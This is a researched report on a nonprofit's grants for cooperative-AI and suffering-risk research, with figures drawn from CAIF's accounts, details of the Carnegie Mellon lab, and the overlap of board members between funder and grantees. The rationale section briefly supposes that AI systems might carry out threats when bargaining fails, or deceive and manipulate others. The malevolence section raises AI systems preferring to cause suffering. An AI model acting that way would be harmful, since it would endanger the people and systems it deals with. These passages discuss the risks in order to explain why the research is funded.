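The audited accounts of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) are the best evidence of what followed the commitment. The table uses its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* and *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*.

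| Period | Grant income | Funder identified |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | None |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | Polaris Ventures |
| 2024 | £2,360,012 | Macroscopic Ventures, for $3.0 million |

Polaris supplied all of CAIF's grant income in 2023. Macroscopic's $3.0 million for 2024 was worth about £2.36 million at that year's exchange rates, so it made up all or nearly all of CAIF's grant income that year too.

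In 2022 CAIF seems to have recorded a grant as income before the money arrived, as charities can do. At the end of that year it had only £201,436 in the bank and listed another £2.26 million under "prepayments and accrued income", which covers money a charity is entitled to but has not yet received. FTX had collapsed seven weeks earlier, holding about $30 million of Polaris's money. The collapse might have delayed a payment, but an ordinary payment schedule would look the same in the accounts. By the end of 2023 CAIF had £3.6 million in cash and was owed almost nothing, so Polaris evidently kept paying after the crash.

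The accounts also show a smaller commitment than $15 million. CAIF put the four-year commitment at £8.95 million in its 2023 report and $11.4 million in its 2024 report. These are about the same sum in two currencies, and $3.6 million less than the original pledge. If the four years began in 2023, the grant recorded in 2022, worth roughly $2.9 million, would fill most of the gap, and start-up money from before July 2022 could fill the rest. If the four years included 2022, the gap remains. It isn't clear from CAIF's accounts when the four years began. CAIF recorded about £6.7 million in grants from July 2022 to the end of 2024. Even if all of it came from CERR under its later names, that is only a little over half of $15 million.

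CAIF passed much of the money on. In 2023 it awarded £1.8 million, nearly all of it to eight universities, with the largest grants going to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. In 2024 it launched fellowships for PhD students and ran a contest in which 197 participants built language-model agents that had to cooperate in text-based worlds. Only 15 of the 878 entries beat the organisers' best baseline agent. CAIF also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and reported that later drafts included most of its additions on risks from interactions between AI systems.

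Lack of money doesn't seem to have limited CAIF. It received about 350 grant applications in 2024 and funded three, for £657,000 in total. It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserves, against a minimum target of about £150,000. It also rewrote its guidelines in the hope of funding more and better proposals.

### Carnegie Mellon and later grants

In September 2021, CERR committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon to start a research group called the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, according to the EA Forum. CLR describes the $3 million as a grant that helped set up the lab. Neither source gives a payment date.

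The lab's head, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, was already working on ideas close to CLR's. In 2020 he and Caspar Oesterheld, who had earlier worked at CLR's predecessor, published a paper on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the instructions people give their AI representatives that leave nobody worse off, however the representatives then play. The surrogate goals on CLR's research list are meant to work similarly.

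Carnegie Mellon also received £308,855 from CAIF in 2023. Adding that to the $3 million would count some of CERR's money twice, because it was already part of CAIF's funding.

The EA Forum wiki names two later grantees, the Institute for Law and AI and New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, but doesn't give the amount of either grant. The New York programme announced a $6 million endowment in May 2024, and the wiki links the announcement to Macroscopic's page. An endowment can have several donors, so $6 million is only an upper limit on what the nonprofit gave to it.

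The link to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group on AI policy, is weaker still. The wiki attaches GovAI's October 2021 relaunch announcement to the nonprofit's page but doesn't include GovAI among the few grantees it names. That suggests a connection, possibly a grant, but is poor evidence for any particular sum.

The nonprofit made around $30 million in grants in 2025, up from about $19 million in known grants and commitments in 2021. CAIF was to receive its share of the 2021 money over several years. The 2025 figure covers all of the nonprofit's grants, so it may include spending on areas other than s-risks. Macroscopic's Idealist profile also lists animal welfare among its areas.

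### The CLR Fund was separate

CLR also runs its own grant fund, whose grants are easy to mistake for CERR's. Donors give to the fund directly, and its managers decide by simple majority whom to support. The managers cannot award grants to CLR because of the conflict of interest. EAF, CLR's parent charity, paid the grants until CLR became independent in late 2021, and paid some of them afterward.

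The grants are far smaller than CERR's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists grants since mid-2020 ranging from $1,300 to $251,060. The largest went to the University of Michigan for research on designing and testing AI agents that bargain. Most of the others supported individual students and researchers.

The two funders are easy to confuse because they had similar interests and shared some people. Jonas Vollmer helped manage the CLR Fund until 2021 while also on CERR's board. The fund gave Oesterheld $100,000 for graduate study, partly because he was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon. That lab was almost certainly the one CERR was paying for.

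### Why fund cooperation to prevent suffering?

In 2020 CLR looked briefly at three possible areas for grants: bargaining between AI systems, malevolent people, and "moral circle expansion", which means getting people to care about a wider range of beings. It was actively looking for grants to make only in the first. This probably explains why CERR's big commitments of 2021 went to cooperative AI, since CERR made them partly on CLR's advice. CERR also invested in Anthropic partly on CLR's advice.

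The case for this work starts from the fact that two AI systems can each do what their developers want and still end up in a damaging conflict. Suppose two systems must divide a resource. One has learned that equal shares are fair, the other that shares should match each side's contribution. Both would rather agree than fight. But if each refuses offers it considers unfair, so that others can't exploit it, neither will accept the other's proposal. Negotiations can also break down if the systems start with different beliefs about how strong or determined the other side is.

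In 2020 CLR proposed that AI developers coordinate on these features before deploying their systems. This matters for s-risks because a system might carry out a threat to cause suffering when bargaining fails. By 2021 CLR was also exploring whether developers could make an AI system bargain cooperatively even if its other goals had gone wrong. If so, the work could reduce suffering even if the rest of AI safety failed.

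The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) itself raises a serious objection to research on cooperation. An AI system that understands others well can cooperate with them better, but it can also deceive and manipulate them better, and a system that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. For a donor particularly worried about threats, careless progress on cooperation could make things worse. CAIF therefore favours skills that raise welfare in a wide range of situations over skills that are equally useful for harm. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires predicting how other people will use a piece of research.

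CAIF also justifies its work on much broader grounds than s-risks. It cites war and climate change as failures of cooperation, and its legal objects don't mention suffering. Someone who thinks s-risks are very unlikely could still support it. For the same reason, it would be misleading to count the whole $15 million as spent directly on preventing astronomical suffering.

### Malevolent people and digital minds

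Better bargaining does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. CLR's work on malevolence began with a 2020 article by David Althaus, CERR's vice president, and Tobias Baumann. The article starts from the record of dictators with highly narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Advanced AI could let such a person control more of the world, and for longer, than past dictators could. CLR was also investigating whether AI systems themselves might develop a preference for causing suffering.

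This area received less attention at first. CLR made less progress than planned in 2021 because an important staff member was ill for most of the year, and its list of what CERR funded that year includes nothing on malevolence. By 2026 the subject was one of Macroscopic's main interests. The EA Forum wiki gives compute governance and information security as examples of the nonprofit's approach. Compute governance means rules about who can use the large numbers of chips that advanced AI needs, and information security can stop someone from stealing a powerful model.

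The New York University grant relates to a third concern, the welfare of AI systems. If some AI systems can suffer, the number of victims could become enormous, because anyone with enough computers can copy software. This could happen without anyone being cruel or even knowing that the systems were suffering. The concern depends on whether software can have experiences, which is unresolved. Research on that question could be useful whatever the answer, since it could also show that there is nothing to worry about.

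### How close was the funder to its grantees?

CERR's leaders also helped run the groups it funded. Donnelly chaired CLR's board in 2021 and 2022, and Althaus sat on it until December 2021, when Vollmer took the seat. Two of CLR's five board members were therefore also on the board of CERR, its most important funder.

Donnelly left CAIF's board on 6 June 2025, and Jesse Clifton joined it the same day. Clifton had led CLR's research on the causes of conflict and is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. CAIF's trustees make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, so someone from the funder has a vote on where much of the money goes next.

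CAIF reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024. This may be correct, because British accounting rules don't treat two organisations as related parties just for sharing a board member.

Funders commonly take seats on their grantees' boards, and this can improve oversight. It can also let a few people who already agree with each other decide what is important, who should work on it and whether the work was good. CLR acknowledged part of this problem in its review of 2021. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of the grants it had recommended to CERR, but it had failed to investigate causes systematically and had mostly looked at "opportunities that we learned about through our existing network". It also had no systematic outside evaluation of its own research.

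CLR planned to keep advising CERR in 2022, but its *Trustees' report* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) says it had advised CERR "in the past". Center on Long-Term Risk (2024) uses the same phrase. The advisory role therefore seems to have ended by about 2023, while the funding continued.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group, criticised CLR's research in a testimonial that CLR published with its appeal for 2023. He was glad that someone was doing CLR's job but saw only occasional, small signs of progress, and thought some of its effort went into "obvious dead-ends". Researchers at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI gave warmer assessments in the same appeal. CLR reported that it had begun to move from the general causes of conflict to specific remedies and to tests on existing language models. A year earlier, it had judged that its best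 ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as training more researchers, or not yet reliable enough to put into practice.
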